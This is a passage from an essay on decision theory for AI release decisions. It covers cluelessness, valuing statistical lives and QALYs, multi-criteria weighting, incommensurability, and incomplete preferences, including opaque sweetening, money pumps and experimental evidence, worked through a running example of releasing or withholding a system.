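*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) rejects the first premise. It proposes setting aside the people for whom one cannot tell which option is better, and deciding on the basis of the rest. In its example, one charity prevents malaria and another grants wishes to sick children. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and a wish is worth 1. But saving lives may also affect whether the world runs out of resources, and the value for future generations is −100 if it does and +50 if it does not. Suppose the chance of running out is 30% with the wish charity, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% with the malaria charity. The expected total is then 6 for the wish charity and between −60 and +15 for the malaria charity. Because 6 lies within that range, neither is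 better overall. If one sets future generations aside, the malaria charity is better, with a value of 10 compared with 1.

If this is right, cluelessness undermines only the verdicts that rest on remote effects. A developer could not justify releasing or withholding a system by claiming to know how it will affect civilisation in 300 years, but could still compare lives saved in hospitals with deaths from a pathogen. One drawback is that the proposal can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues reply that a version designed for sequences of choices still prevents people from giving up value for nothing.

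Setting aside remote effects does not always settle the decision either, because some near effects are just as hard to judge. In a discussion of the proposal, also titled *Bracketing Cluelessness*, one commenter doubts that anyone can tell whether a given intervention prevents an AI catastrophe or causes one. In the running example, release is assumed to make a pandemic more likely. But if the system helps vaccine researchers as much as it helps attackers, the developer may not know whether release raises the danger or lowers it. Bracketing would then exclude pandemic victims and count only the 20,000 patients saved each year, so it would favor general release because nobody could tell whether release was dangerous.

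## Can lives, income, liberty and knowledge be weighed on one scale?

Every score in the running example is a number of lives. A real release would also raise some people's incomes, spread knowledge, and change how much privacy and liberty people have. To include these in the expected-utility formula, someone has to set an exchange rate, which is how much of one good is worth giving up for a unit of another. Governments have done this for decades in decisions about road safety, clean air and medicines.

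### The value of a statistical life

Economists convert lives into money by finding out what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 has a "value of a statistical life" of $1,000 ÷ 1/10,000, or $10 million. The US health department (HHS, 2021) explains the figure using a group of people. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 for that reduction, they pay $10 million in total, and one fewer of them should die that year. The figure is a price for small changes in risk, so it does not imply that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

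Most estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. Analysts compare pay with deaths at work, adjust statistically for other differences between jobs, and calculate how much extra workers receive for accepting a little more risk. Others study purchases such as smoke detectors, or ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) describes how officials averaged nine wage studies to get $9.1 million in 2012 prices, after excluding others, including one that implied $36 million. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value at $14.2 million in 2025 prices.

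Suppose a system would raise national income by $50 billion a year but cause 3,000 extra deaths. At $14.2 million each, the deaths count as a loss of $42.6 billion, so release is worthwhile. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also has its analysts test values from $7.9 million to $18.5 million. At $18.5 million each, the deaths count as a loss of $55.5 billion, so release is not worthwhile.

The wage method assumes that workers know the risks of their jobs and have other jobs to choose from. Its results also depend on wealth, because richer people can pay more for the same safety. In the estimates that the US Department of Transportation cites, a 10% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by between 5% and 10%. If that relationship held between countries, a life in a country with a twentieth of American income would count for between $0.7 million and about $3 million. A developer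 could then lower the estimated cost of a dangerous trial by moving it to a poor country. The department avoids this within the United States by using one value for everybody, whatever their age or income. That seems fair, but it relies on a judgement that lives count equally rather than on what people pay for safety.

The method also fails for very large risks. At $14.2 million each, the deaths of all eight billion people would count as a loss of about $114,000 trillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. Removing a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would then be worth about everything the world produces in a year, which nobody could give up and survive. The department warns that a constant value does not suit much larger risks, because people cannot keep paying in proportion once the payments take up a large part of their income. On the other hand, the total may be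 too small, because what people pay for their own safety leaves out the generations who would never be born.

### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, to avoid pricing lives directly. They multiply years of life by a quality score, where full health is 1 and death is 0. A state that people judge worse than death gets a negative score, as *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland* explains.

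To find the quality weights, researchers have patients describe their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Members of the public then judge how good or bad each resulting state of health would be. Researchers often ask them how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. If the answer is seven, the state gets a weight of 0.7.

Suppose a patient on standard care would live eight years at a quality of life of 0.5, which is 4 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A new drug would give ten years at 0.7, which is 7 QALYs. If the drug costs £99,000 more than standard care, each extra QALY costs £33,000. NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the health service in England, now uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so it would probably recommend the drug. It probably would not have done so under its earlier range of £20,000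 to £30,000.

The government chose the new range, and NICE (2025) says one aim was to support the life sciences industry. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* links the change to trade negotiations. The exchange rate between money and health therefore rose for reasons that had little to do with how much a year of health is worth to a patient.

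QALY weights do not favour the rich as willingness to pay does, because a rich person has no more years to trade than a poor one. But the method assumes that two years at 0.5 are as good as one year in full health, and that it doesn't matter who gets them. Even NICE departs from this by accepting up to £300,000 per QALY for treatments for very rare diseases. A bigger limitation for AI is that the questionnaire covers only health. A system that read everyone's private messages would lower the QALY total only if it made people ill, anxious or depressed.

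### Scoring with swing weights

Multi-criteria decision analysis can include goods that have neither a price nor a health weight. A UK government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, sets out the steps. A group chooses its criteria, scores the worst option on each criterion 0 and the best 100, and places the others in between. It then weights the criteria, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results for each option.

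The weights should reflect the "swing", meaning how much the difference between the worst and best option matters. A family buying a car may care about safety more than anything else, but if all the cars on its list are about equally safe, safety should have little weight.

In this invented version for the running example, the scores at p = 0.15% are fixed, so general release saves 5,000 lives a year and limited release saves 6,500. Staff must read users' conversations to catch misuse. The group gives the swing in lives a weight of 100, the swings in income and privacy 40 each, and the swing in knowledge 20. These weights add up to 200, so the group halves them to get percentages.

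| | Lives | Income | Privacy | Knowledge | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | |
| General release | 77 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68.5 |
| Limited release | 100 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 20 |

Limited release wins, but if the group moves ten percentage points of weight from privacy to income, general release wins by 78.5 to 72. The UK guide includes a similar reversal in its own example and recommends testing the weights this way.

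The weights also imply exchange rates that the group can check. Privacy has two fifths of the weight of lives, so the whole swing in privacy counts as much as 2,600 lives a year (two fifths of 6,500). Anyone who finds that rate absurd has reason to ask for different weights.

Adding the scores assumes that a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes two ways to limit such trade-offs. Before adding the scores, a group can reject any option that falls below a minimum on some criterion, or it can use "outranking" methods, which produce an order of preference but no totals.

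Weights also depend on how an analyst frames the question. Martin Weber and colleagues found in 1988 that people give a criterion more total weight when it is split into several parts. A developer who replaced "income" with "hospital savings", "drug sales" and "new jobs" could therefore tilt the result towards general release. The list of options matters too. If the group drops the option of holding back, the swing in lives shrinks from 6,500 to 1,500, and keeping the weight at 50% would treat 1,500 lives as mattering as much as 6,500 did before.

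Surveys about money have a similar weakness. The US Department of Transportation notes that the amounts people say they would pay do not reliably rise in proportion to the risk. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and $1,200 to remove a 2 in 10,000 risk values a statistical life at $10 million by the first answer and $6 million by the second.

### Does every choice imply an exchange rate?

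Economists often reply that a decision implies an exchange rate even if nobody names one. A developer who gives up 3,000 lives a year to keep users' conversations private has treated that privacy as worth at least that many lives. If the developer never works this out, nobody can challenge it. The 272-expert survey's definition of a catastrophe has a hidden rate of $100,000 a life, less than a hundredth of the US government's figure.

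In a comparison of dollar costs with dollar benefits, a benefit without a figure counts as zero, even though the effect is real. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency decided to stop putting a money value on better health when it sets pollution limits, while still counting the costs to industry. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the harm from extra air pollution after the repeal of standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

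This is a good argument for publishing the rates that a decision implies and comparing them with those implied by other decisions, but it does not show that a correct rate exists. A single choice shows only a limit on the rate, since a developer who gives up 3,000 lives for privacy might have given up 300,000. People can also choose without believing in any rate, much as they can act without a precise value for p. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces a moderate view to Aristotle, who thought that very different goods have no common unit but that money could measure them well enough for practical purposes.

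### What incommensurability is

Two outcomes are incommensurable if neither is better and yet they are not equally good. Anyone who calls two outcomes incommensurable has to say in what respect they are being compared, because one may clearly save more lives and the other clearly leave people freer, while neither is better overall.

Outcomes that lack a common unit are not necessarily incommensurable in this sense. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, uses the word more broadly, for any things that no single unit can measure, but stresses that people can often still rank them. For example, giving a bonus to charity may be morally better than spending it on a car, even though nobody can say by how many units.

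Incommensurability also differs from ignorance, because it can remain when every fact is known. If a developer doesn't know which of two systems saves more lives, a trial could settle the question.

It is also not the same as one value always outranking another. The philosopher James Griffin called it "trumping" when any amount of one good is better than any amount of another. If privacy trumped life, reading one person's email would be worse than letting a million people die. Griffin's "discontinuity" is more plausible: enough of one good outranks any amount of another, though a little of it does not. For example, saving a billion lives might be better than any quantity of entertaining videos, even if avoiding one minor injury is not. In both cases the outcomes can be ranked, which makes the choice easier. Even someone with the extreme view that no number of lives saved could justify ending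 private communication is ranking the two outcomes.

Regret is not a reliable sign of incommensurability either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains why, using Griffin's point about irreplaceable goods. Someone who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate can still miss the chocolate, because more vanilla doesn't replace it. Similarly, a developer might be sure that saving more lives is better and still regret the freedom that people lost.

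### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers' main argument that some outcomes are incommensurable starts from a hard choice and makes one side slightly better. Take two outcomes, both certain:

- **Outcome A:** the system saves 8,000 lives a year, and fifty organisations control what it can do.
- **Outcome B:** the system saves 5,000 lives a year, and its abilities are open to everyone.

A saves more lives, while B spreads knowledge and keeps fifty organisations from having so much power over everyone else. Now let A+ be the same as A, except that it saves 8,100 lives. The argument runs as follows:

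1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good.

The first premise and the conclusion together imply that A and B are incommensurable. According to the fourth premise, if A and B were exactly equal, even one extra life on one side would settle the choice, just as an extra gram tips a balance holding equal weights.

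Some people will reject the first premise because they think 3,000 lives a year obviously matter more than openness. They can lower A's figure until the choice becomes hard, say at 6,000, and then ask whether 100 more lives would settle it. The argument fails only for someone whose exchange rate between lives and openness is precise to within 100 lives, and hardly anyone has a rate that precise.

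### Four explanations

Joseph Raz accepted the argument and concluded that such outcomes are incomparable, meaning that no relation of value holds between them. In Raz's example, a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and slightly improving the legal career would still not make it better than the musical one. Raz also thought that refusing to compare some goods is part of valuing them. In Raz's view, a person who would consider an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month has not understood companionship, even if they turn the offer down.

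The best objection to Raz starts with B−, an outcome that is open to all but saves only ten lives a year. A is clearly better than B−. We can then improve B− by one life at a time until it becomes B. If A and B are incomparable, then at some point a single extra life made two comparable outcomes incomparable, which is hard to believe.

Chang uses this reasoning to argue that A and B are comparable through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called being "on a par". Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and their work was too different for them to be exactly equal in creativity, but comparing them still makes sense. Critics answer that the step-by-step reasoning resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. If many harmless-looking steps can lead to a false conclusion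 there, they may do so here too, and the main argument for parity fails.

John Broome thinks that the cause is vagueness. For some people, it is neither true nor false that they are bald. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that A is better than B. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. Suppose A's figure rises one life at a time from 5,000 to 20,000. At first B is better, and by the end A is. If the two were incommensurable over some middle stretch, "A is better" and "B is better" would both be false there. The upper edge of this stretch would surely be vague, so at the edge "B is better" would be false and "A is better" would be neither true nor false. But Broome holds that if the first claim is false and the second is not, A has the advantage and must be better, just as the slightest tilt of a pair of scales shows which object is heavier. The edge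 would then be sharp, which is implausible, so Broome concludes that there is no such stretch.

Chang replies that the comparison with scales works only for things that have units, such as weight, and not for all values. This reply is a serious problem for Broome's proof, though A and B could still be a case of vagueness. The simpler version of the view is attractive because everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague. But if vagueness were the only difficulty, people could settle the matter by agreeing on a definition, as a barbers' club might agree on who counts as bald. A dispute about whether fifty organisations should control a powerful technology seems to be about more than what a word means.

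According to the ignorance view, either one outcome is better or the two are exactly equal, but people cannot tell which. The extra 100 lives do not settle the choice because they are too few to remove the doubt. In support of this view, people often find, after long experience, that a choice they thought impossible had a good answer. But A and B are certain and can be described as fully as one likes, so defenders have to say that a precise exchange rate between lives and openness exists, although nobody has found it and no experiment could reveal it. Derek Parfit thought that some comparisons would remain imprecise even for someone who knew all the facts, and that seems more likely here.

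### What a decision-maker should do

The explanations lead to somewhat different advice about A and B:

| Explanation | Advice |
|---|---|
| Incomparability | For Raz, choose either, because good reasons support each. For Chang, no choice between incomparable options can be justified |
| Parity | Choose either, then commit to it |
| Vagueness | Neither choice is clearly right or clearly wrong, so draw a line openly and apply it to similar cases |
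| Ignorance | Look for evidence or arguments that would reveal the ranking, and use the best guess if the decision cannot wait |

The disagreement over incomparability depends on what justifies a choice. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as every alternative from choosing one when no alternative is better. If options A and B are incomparable, both pass the second test but neither passes the first. The second test is more useful to a developer who must choose between them, because the first rules out both.

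As with a permissive rule for probabilities, permission to choose either outcome can lead to a loss, because a developer could move from A+ to B and then to A, which saves 100 fewer lives than A+. Chang answers that committing to one of two options on a par gives the chooser a new reason to stay with it. Broome allows people to change their minds if they disown the earlier choice, but finds it puzzling if they endorse both choices at once. Chang's advice is safer for a developer because hospitals and users will have made plans that depend on the first choice.

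### Where incommensurability ends

Choices between incommensurable values are not always hard. Chang points out that an outstanding example of one value is usually easy to compare with a trivial example of another. Two careers may be on a par, but a large enough rise in salary can make one better. If A saved 500,000 lives a year and B still saved 5,000, most people would choose A without much hesitation.

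A decision-maker can look for the points at which a comparison becomes easy. Suppose the members of a panel all agree that B is better if A saves fewer than 6,000 lives a year, and that A is better if it saves more than 12,000. Since B saves 5,000, they value openness at somewhere between 1,000 and 7,000 lives a year. This is an imprecise exchange rate, and it leaves both A and A+ unranked against B. It still settles many other cases:

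| Lives saved with fifty organisations in control | Lives saved with open access | Difference | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | 5,000 | 500 | Open access |
| 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | Neither |
| 8,100 | 5,000 | 3,100 | Neither |
| 30,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | Control by fifty organisations |
| 4,000 | 5,000 | −1,000 | Open access, which is better in both respects |

The table covers only outcomes that are known with certainty, and how to choose when they are also uncertain is a separate question. But the table shows that a developer cannot defend open access just by saying that lives and openness have no common measure. If open access would cause 25,000 deaths a year, the developer would have to argue that openness is worth more than three times the panel's highest figure.

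## What can be chosen rationally when outcomes are both incommensurable and uncertain?

A panel that can only place the value of openness between two figures can still rank many outcomes that are certain. The same method works for uncertain ones. The developer calculates each option's expected score at every exchange rate the panel accepts, and ranks one option above another only if it scores higher at all of them. The preferences are incomplete because some pairs of options stay unranked, though often fewer than one might expect.

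### A set of exchange rates

Suppose the panel in the running example thinks that letting everyone use the system is worth between 1,000 and 10,000 lives a year. Only general release provides this openness, so its score becomes 20,000 − 10,000,000p + w, where w is the value of openness in lives. Limited release still scores 8,000 − 1,000,000p. General release is therefore ahead by:

12,000 + w − 9,000,000p

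At the lowest rate, w = 1,000, general release beats limited release when p is below about 0.144%. At the highest rate, w = 10,000, it does so when p is below about 0.244%. General release is therefore better at every rate when p is below the first threshold, and limited release is better at every rate when p is above the second. The value of openness decides between them only when p is in the narrow range between the two thresholds.

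| Yearly disaster probability p | General release | Limited release | Holding back | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +11,000 to +20,000 | +7,000 | 0 | General release |
| 0.15% | +6,000 to +15,000 | +6,500 | 0 | General or limited release |
| 0.2% | +1,000 to +10,000 | +6,000 | 0 | General or limited release |
| 0.25% | −4,000 to +5,000 | +5,500 | 0 | Limited release |
| 1% | −79,000 to −70,000 | −2,000 | 0 | Holding back |

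The two experts who put p at 0.1% and 1% each get a definite answer, even though the highest value for openness is ten times the lowest. Inside the band, the developer can still rule out holding back, because limited release beats it at every rate. A developer should therefore check whether p falls in the band before saying that it cannot decide. If p is a range, the answer is definite only if one option is best at every combination of p and w. With p anywhere from 0.05% to 2%, none of the three options can be ruled out, and better evidence about p would help more than a longer argument about openness. If testing brought the upper end down to 0.14%, general release would be best at every value of w.

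Theorists have studied preferences of this kind since the 1960s. Before then, they usually assumed, often for mathematical convenience, that a rational person either prefers one of any two options or finds them equally good, as Doody notes in *Hard Choices Made Harder*. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed an expected utility theory without this assumption. One of its theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) added the conditions needed to repair it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that if a person's preferences meet the other standard conditions, a set of utility functions can represent them. One option is then at least as good as another exactly when it has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. Each exchange rate between 1,000 and 10,000 lives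 corresponds to one such function.

At the lower edge of the band, general release ties with limited release at a rate of 1,000 lives and wins at every other rate, so the theory needs a rule for whether general release then counts as better. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, identified the preferences for which "better" can mean a higher score under every function. None of these theorems determines which exchange rates belong in the set.

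### The puzzle of the two boxes

The exchange-rate rule has a consequence that some philosophers reject, which comes up in a puzzle called opaque sweetening, from *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010). Suppose you have no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and adding a dollar to either would not change that. Out of your sight, someone tosses a coin to decide which holiday voucher goes in the left box and which goes in the right. You then see them add a dollar to the right box. You may take one box.

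| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Skiing + $1 | Beach + $1 |
| Left box | Beach | Skiing |

The argument for having to take the right box is that both boxes give an even chance of either holiday, but the right one adds a dollar. In a simpler game, there is a single box containing a voucher for one of the two holidays, and you can take it with or without a dollar. Everyone should take the dollar in that game, and its chances and prizes are identical to those in the two-box game.

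The argument that you may take either box is based on what the boxes actually contain. If the coin landed heads, you are choosing between skiing with a dollar and the beach. If it landed tails, you are choosing between the beach with a dollar and skiing. You have no preference in either case. You therefore know that you would not prefer the right box if you could see into both, so it seems odd that you should have to take it because you can't.

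The puzzle also arises when the stakes are serious. A review of Hare's later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a rescuer who has no preference between saving one person in three hours and saving a different person in two and a half. The rescuer may not know which person is in which situation.

The exchange-rate rule requires choosing the right-hand box, because its expected value is exactly a dollar higher whatever a skiing holiday is worth in beach holidays. Anyone who uses the rule should know the objections to it.

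### What each answer gives up

Hare leans towards prospectism, on which an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one coherent way of filling the gaps in a person's preferences. The right box has the highest expected utility under all of them, so on this theory it is impermissible to take the left box.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend the opposite answer with a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an action if its result is no worse than that of any alternative, however the world turns out. Both boxes pass this test. They also explain the single-box game differently. You should take the dollar there because you will be better off whichever voucher the box contains, even if the chances are uneven. Prospectism treats the two games alike only when the chances are exactly even.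 If a die gives the right box a one in six chance of skiing and the left box five in six, prospectism permits either box, despite the dollar. This is less of a problem for prospectism than it may seem, because someone might take the left box for its much better chance of skiing.

Bales and colleagues have a stronger reply to another of Hare's arguments, which is that the dollar is a reason to take the right box and there seems to be no reason to take the left one. They describe a case in which counting reasons this way goes wrong. Your house has burnt down, and a charity offers you one of two boxes, whose contents depend on a coin toss you haven't seen. If the coin landed heads, the left box has a voucher for a casual clothes shop, the right box has a voucher for a suit shop, and both have a suit. If it landed tails, the vouchers are swapped and neither box has a suit. The right box also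 contains a dollar either way. You would much prefer a suit plus the casual voucher to anything else, and only the left box can contain both. Yet if you list the parts separately, both boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, and the right box has an extra dollar. Goods have to be valued in combination, so the dollar alone does not show that the right box is better.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the right box with a different argument. They appeal to stochastic dominance, the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of prizes you like better. They first argue against the idea that you may defer to what you would think if you knew everything. Suppose one ticket pays a slightly better prize if a coin lands heads, and another pays it if the coin lands tails. You will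 prefer one of the tickets once you see how the coin landed, but you should be indifferent between them before then.

Their main argument uses an apple, an orange and poison. Everyone should be indifferent between getting the apple on heads and poison on tails, and getting them the other way round. The same goes for the orange and poison. Now take four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
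|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping poison with a fruit, so you should be indifferent between each neighbouring pair, and therefore between the first and the last. The first and last both give poison in state 3, so that state can be ignored. They otherwise differ only by swapping the apple and the orange, so you should be indifferent to that swap even if you cannot compare the fruits. In the holiday puzzle, this means you should not care which voucher goes with heads. If the vouchers in the right box changed places, it would beat the left box by a dollar on both heads and tails, so the right box should be better than the left even without the swap.

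This argument counts against Competitiveness, because its defenders must reject one of several principles that look harmless. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) gives another reason to doubt it. In its example, Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each additional one as much as the last and neither likes nor dislikes risk, but she often cannot compare a number of marbles with a number of matchsticks. One gamble loses her four matchsticks on heads and wins her four on tails. Another, on the same toss, loses her two marbles on heads and wins her four on tails. The first is worth nothing on average and the second is worth one marble, so she should prefer the second. But on heads she cannot rank losing four matchsticks against losing two marbles, and on tails she cannot rank winning four matchsticks against winning four marbles. Competitiveness therefore allows her to take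 the first gamble, which conflicts with the ordinary practice of valuing a gamble over a single good at its average.

Lederman's main puzzle causes trouble for the exchange-rate rule instead. In what Lederman calls the Hard Game, heads wins Mira four matchsticks and costs her two marbles, while tails wins her four marbles and costs her two matchsticks. She does not prefer either result to what she has now. Three plausible principles then conflict:

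- **Unidimensional Expectations:** a gamble in which only one good varies is worth its average.
- **Independence:** if one gamble is at least as good as another, this stays true when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third gamble.
- **Negative Dominance:** nobody should prefer one gamble to another unless they prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second.

The proof starts with a four-sided die. Depending on the roll, Mira wins four matchsticks, loses four matchsticks, wins four marbles or loses four marbles. By the first two principles, rolling it is exactly as good as doing nothing. Adding four marbles to the result that loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result that loses marbles, must therefore make rolling the die better than doing nothing. In two of the improved die's four results, Mira wins four marbles and loses either four matchsticks or none,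 a prospect as good as winning four marbles and losing two matchsticks. The other two results are together as good as winning four matchsticks and losing two marbles. The improved die is therefore as good as the Hard Game, so Mira must prefer the Hard Game to doing nothing, which violates Negative Dominance.

The exchange-rate rule gives up Negative Dominance, because the Hard Game yields one marble and one matchstick on average, which is a gain at any exchange rate. Francis and Gustafsson think this is the right principle to drop. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days' holiday to an even chance of a job that pays $100,000 with 55 days or one that pays $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both money and holidays steadily should prefer the certain job, even if they could not rank it against either of the gamble's possible outcomes.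 Lederman is less sure, and develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance but drops Independence.

The case for the exchange-rate rule is stronger when a choice is repeated. If Mira played the Hard Game a hundred times, she would probably finish with about a hundred more of each good. A company that makes many small decisions can likewise expect its gains and losses to even out, but it can't expect this when it makes a single release of a very powerful system.

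| View | Must you take the box with the dollar? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectism, and Francis and Gustafsson | Yes | Competitiveness and Negative Dominance |
| Bales and colleagues | No | Stochastic dominance |
| Lederman's alternative | Yes | Competitiveness and Independence |

Doody doubts that any theory can satisfy every plausible principle. Suppose $20 is in the right box, and you can either pay $2.50 for that box or roll a die. If you roll a one, you get the left box. Otherwise, you get the right box free. Rolling has a five in six chance of giving you a result you prefer, and otherwise gives you one that you don't think is worse, so it seems that you should at least be allowed to roll. But Doody shows that you are required to pay if you accept a set of principles chosen to be less controversial than those in the original puzzle, including transitivity (if X is better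 than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z). The exchange-rate rule also favors paying, because it leaves you $17.50 on top of a holiday, while rolling gives you an average of $16.67. Doody thinks the most promising responses are to deny that rolling is always permissible in such cases, or to give up transitivity.

This dispute doesn't change the thresholds in the running example, where only general release provides openness. Even if the value of openness depended on whether a disaster happened that year, its average would still lie between 1,000 and 10,000 lives. The dispute would matter if events outside the developer's control, such as a court ruling, could determine which option provided openness.

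### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that costs someone money and gains them nothing. Bales and colleagues describe one for people with incomplete preferences. Suppose you own A and have no preference between A and B, or between A and B+, a slightly better version of B. You swap A for B, pay ten cents to upgrade to B+, and swap that for A. You now own A again but have ten cents less, and you could repeat the trades.

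In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) finds an argument of this type compelling and concludes that rational preferences are complete. If so, the developer would have to settle on a single value for openness rather than leave it anywhere between 1,000 and 10,000 lives.

One reply is that incomplete preferences permit these trades but do not require them. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is in a worse position, because they want to make each swap. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that the arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best arguments against such cycles. Money-pump arguments, unlike theorems about utility, need substantive assumptions. *There are no coherence theorems*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about whether advanced AI agents would have complete preferences, argues that a crucial one of these assumptions is probably false.

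A person with incomplete preferences could avoid the loss by refusing every swap except for something strictly better. This would stop the pump above at the first step, but it can also mean missing gains. If you own A, and accepting B would later let you exchange it for A+, refusing leaves you with A instead of A+. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes comparing whole plans instead. At each step, you consider the acceptable plans still open to you and avoid any that is worse than another plan you could have followed earlier. If you had passed up A+, you would then not end up with A as long as some other acceptable plan remained.

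*On money pumps* proves, more generally, that behaviour can break all the standard consistency assumptions and still be safe from money pumps. The need to avoid exploitation is therefore not enough to show that preferences must be complete, but it does give a developer good reason to record the options it has turned down and check new proposals against them.

### Evidence that people have such gaps

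Incomplete preferences are hard to observe because people who cannot rank two options usually pick one anyway. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) describe an experiment designed to detect them. They showed 218 students in Toronto pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each shape, the students stated what chance of winning in a lottery would be as good as betting on that shape. They could give a single figure or a range, and if the lottery's chance fell inside the range, the computer picked between the bet and the lottery at random. The students also chose between the two bets, or set odds for a random choice between them.

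Someone who gives a range may be unable to rank the options, or may simply like to hedge. But cautious people who hedge should put a low value on each bet, and in the leading theories of such caution, the upper ends of their two ranges add up to at most 100%. When students gave ranges, the upper ends added up to 126% on average.

In 53% of rounds, the students' choices fitted ordinary expected utility. They gave at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 90% of those rounds, their choices were inconsistent with the leading theories of cautious but complete preferences, and in 43% they were inconsistent even with a much broader class of theories. About 73% of the students made choices inconsistent with the broader class at least once. Carelessness is not a good explanation, because students who did well on a quiz about the rules behaved similarly, and students took longer over the rounds in which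 their choices were inconsistent with the broader class.

One comparison resembles the problem of conflicting values, because two squares can be compared by the length of one side, but comparing two rectangles means combining two lengths. The students picked the larger shape about equally often (58% for squares and 55% for rectangles), but they gave ranges for 32% of the square pairs and 54% of the rectangle pairs. The extra dimension made them less able to rank the bets.

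The experiment still tested uncertain beliefs, since everyone wanted the money and the only question was which shape was larger. It provides no direct evidence that people have gaps in their preferences when they compare lives with liberty, though it would be surprising if they found that comparison easier. It does show that many people choose to randomise between two options they can't rank, as participants did with the bets in 91% of the rounds where they gave a range.

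### Choosing between the remaining options

If p is 0.2%, neither general nor limited release is ruled out. General release is better if openness is worth more than 6,000 lives a year and worse if it is worth less, and the panel's range includes values above and below that figure. The developer could toss a coin, as the students in effect did, which is quick and favours nobody. But people who lose a relative to a disaster, or who are denied access to the system, can fairly ask for a reason for the choice, which a coin toss doesn't provide.

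Ruth Chang's advice to commit to one option works well for someone choosing a career, because that person lives with the result. A developer's commitment could explain why the developer doesn't change its plans every month, but it gives an outsider no reason to accept the risk.

A vote gives outsiders a say. Suppose five people value openness at 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000 lives a year. At p = 0.2%, three of them should vote for limited release. They could also vote on the exchange rate itself and use the median, 5,000, which leads to the same choice. Using the average would encourage exaggeration, because the last voter could raise it to more than 200,000 by answering one million, without changing the median. Voting works less well when several values are in dispute. Different majorities may then prefer general release to limited release, limited release to holding back, and holding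 back to general release, so the result depends on the order of the votes. Someone also has to decide who votes, since a pandemic would spread beyond the country that held the vote.

Public deliberation can change the range before anyone votes. If the three people with the lowest figures heard how much small clinics depended on open access and all moved to 7,000, general release would win at every remaining rate. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, argues that such a process suits AI policy better than technical calculation because the problems are complex and contested. Fourie's framework has three stages: agreeing on procedures, arguing about what is at stake, and reaching a decision that somebody is accountable for. It starts from what a system would enable people to do, because Fourie thinks current rules concentrate on risk. The EU's AI Act, for example, has no mechanism for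 assessing benefits to society alongside the dangers. However, deliberation takes time, tends to favour people who have time to attend, and may leave the range as wide as before.

There is a reasonable case for letting the developer decide how to weigh the outcomes. It can decide quickly, it knows the system, and companies make similar judgements about cars and medicines within limits set by law. Customers who dislike how one developer weighs the outcomes may be able to choose another developer. Governments are not neutral either, since the British government, as noted earlier, changed the price it puts on a year of health partly to support an industry.

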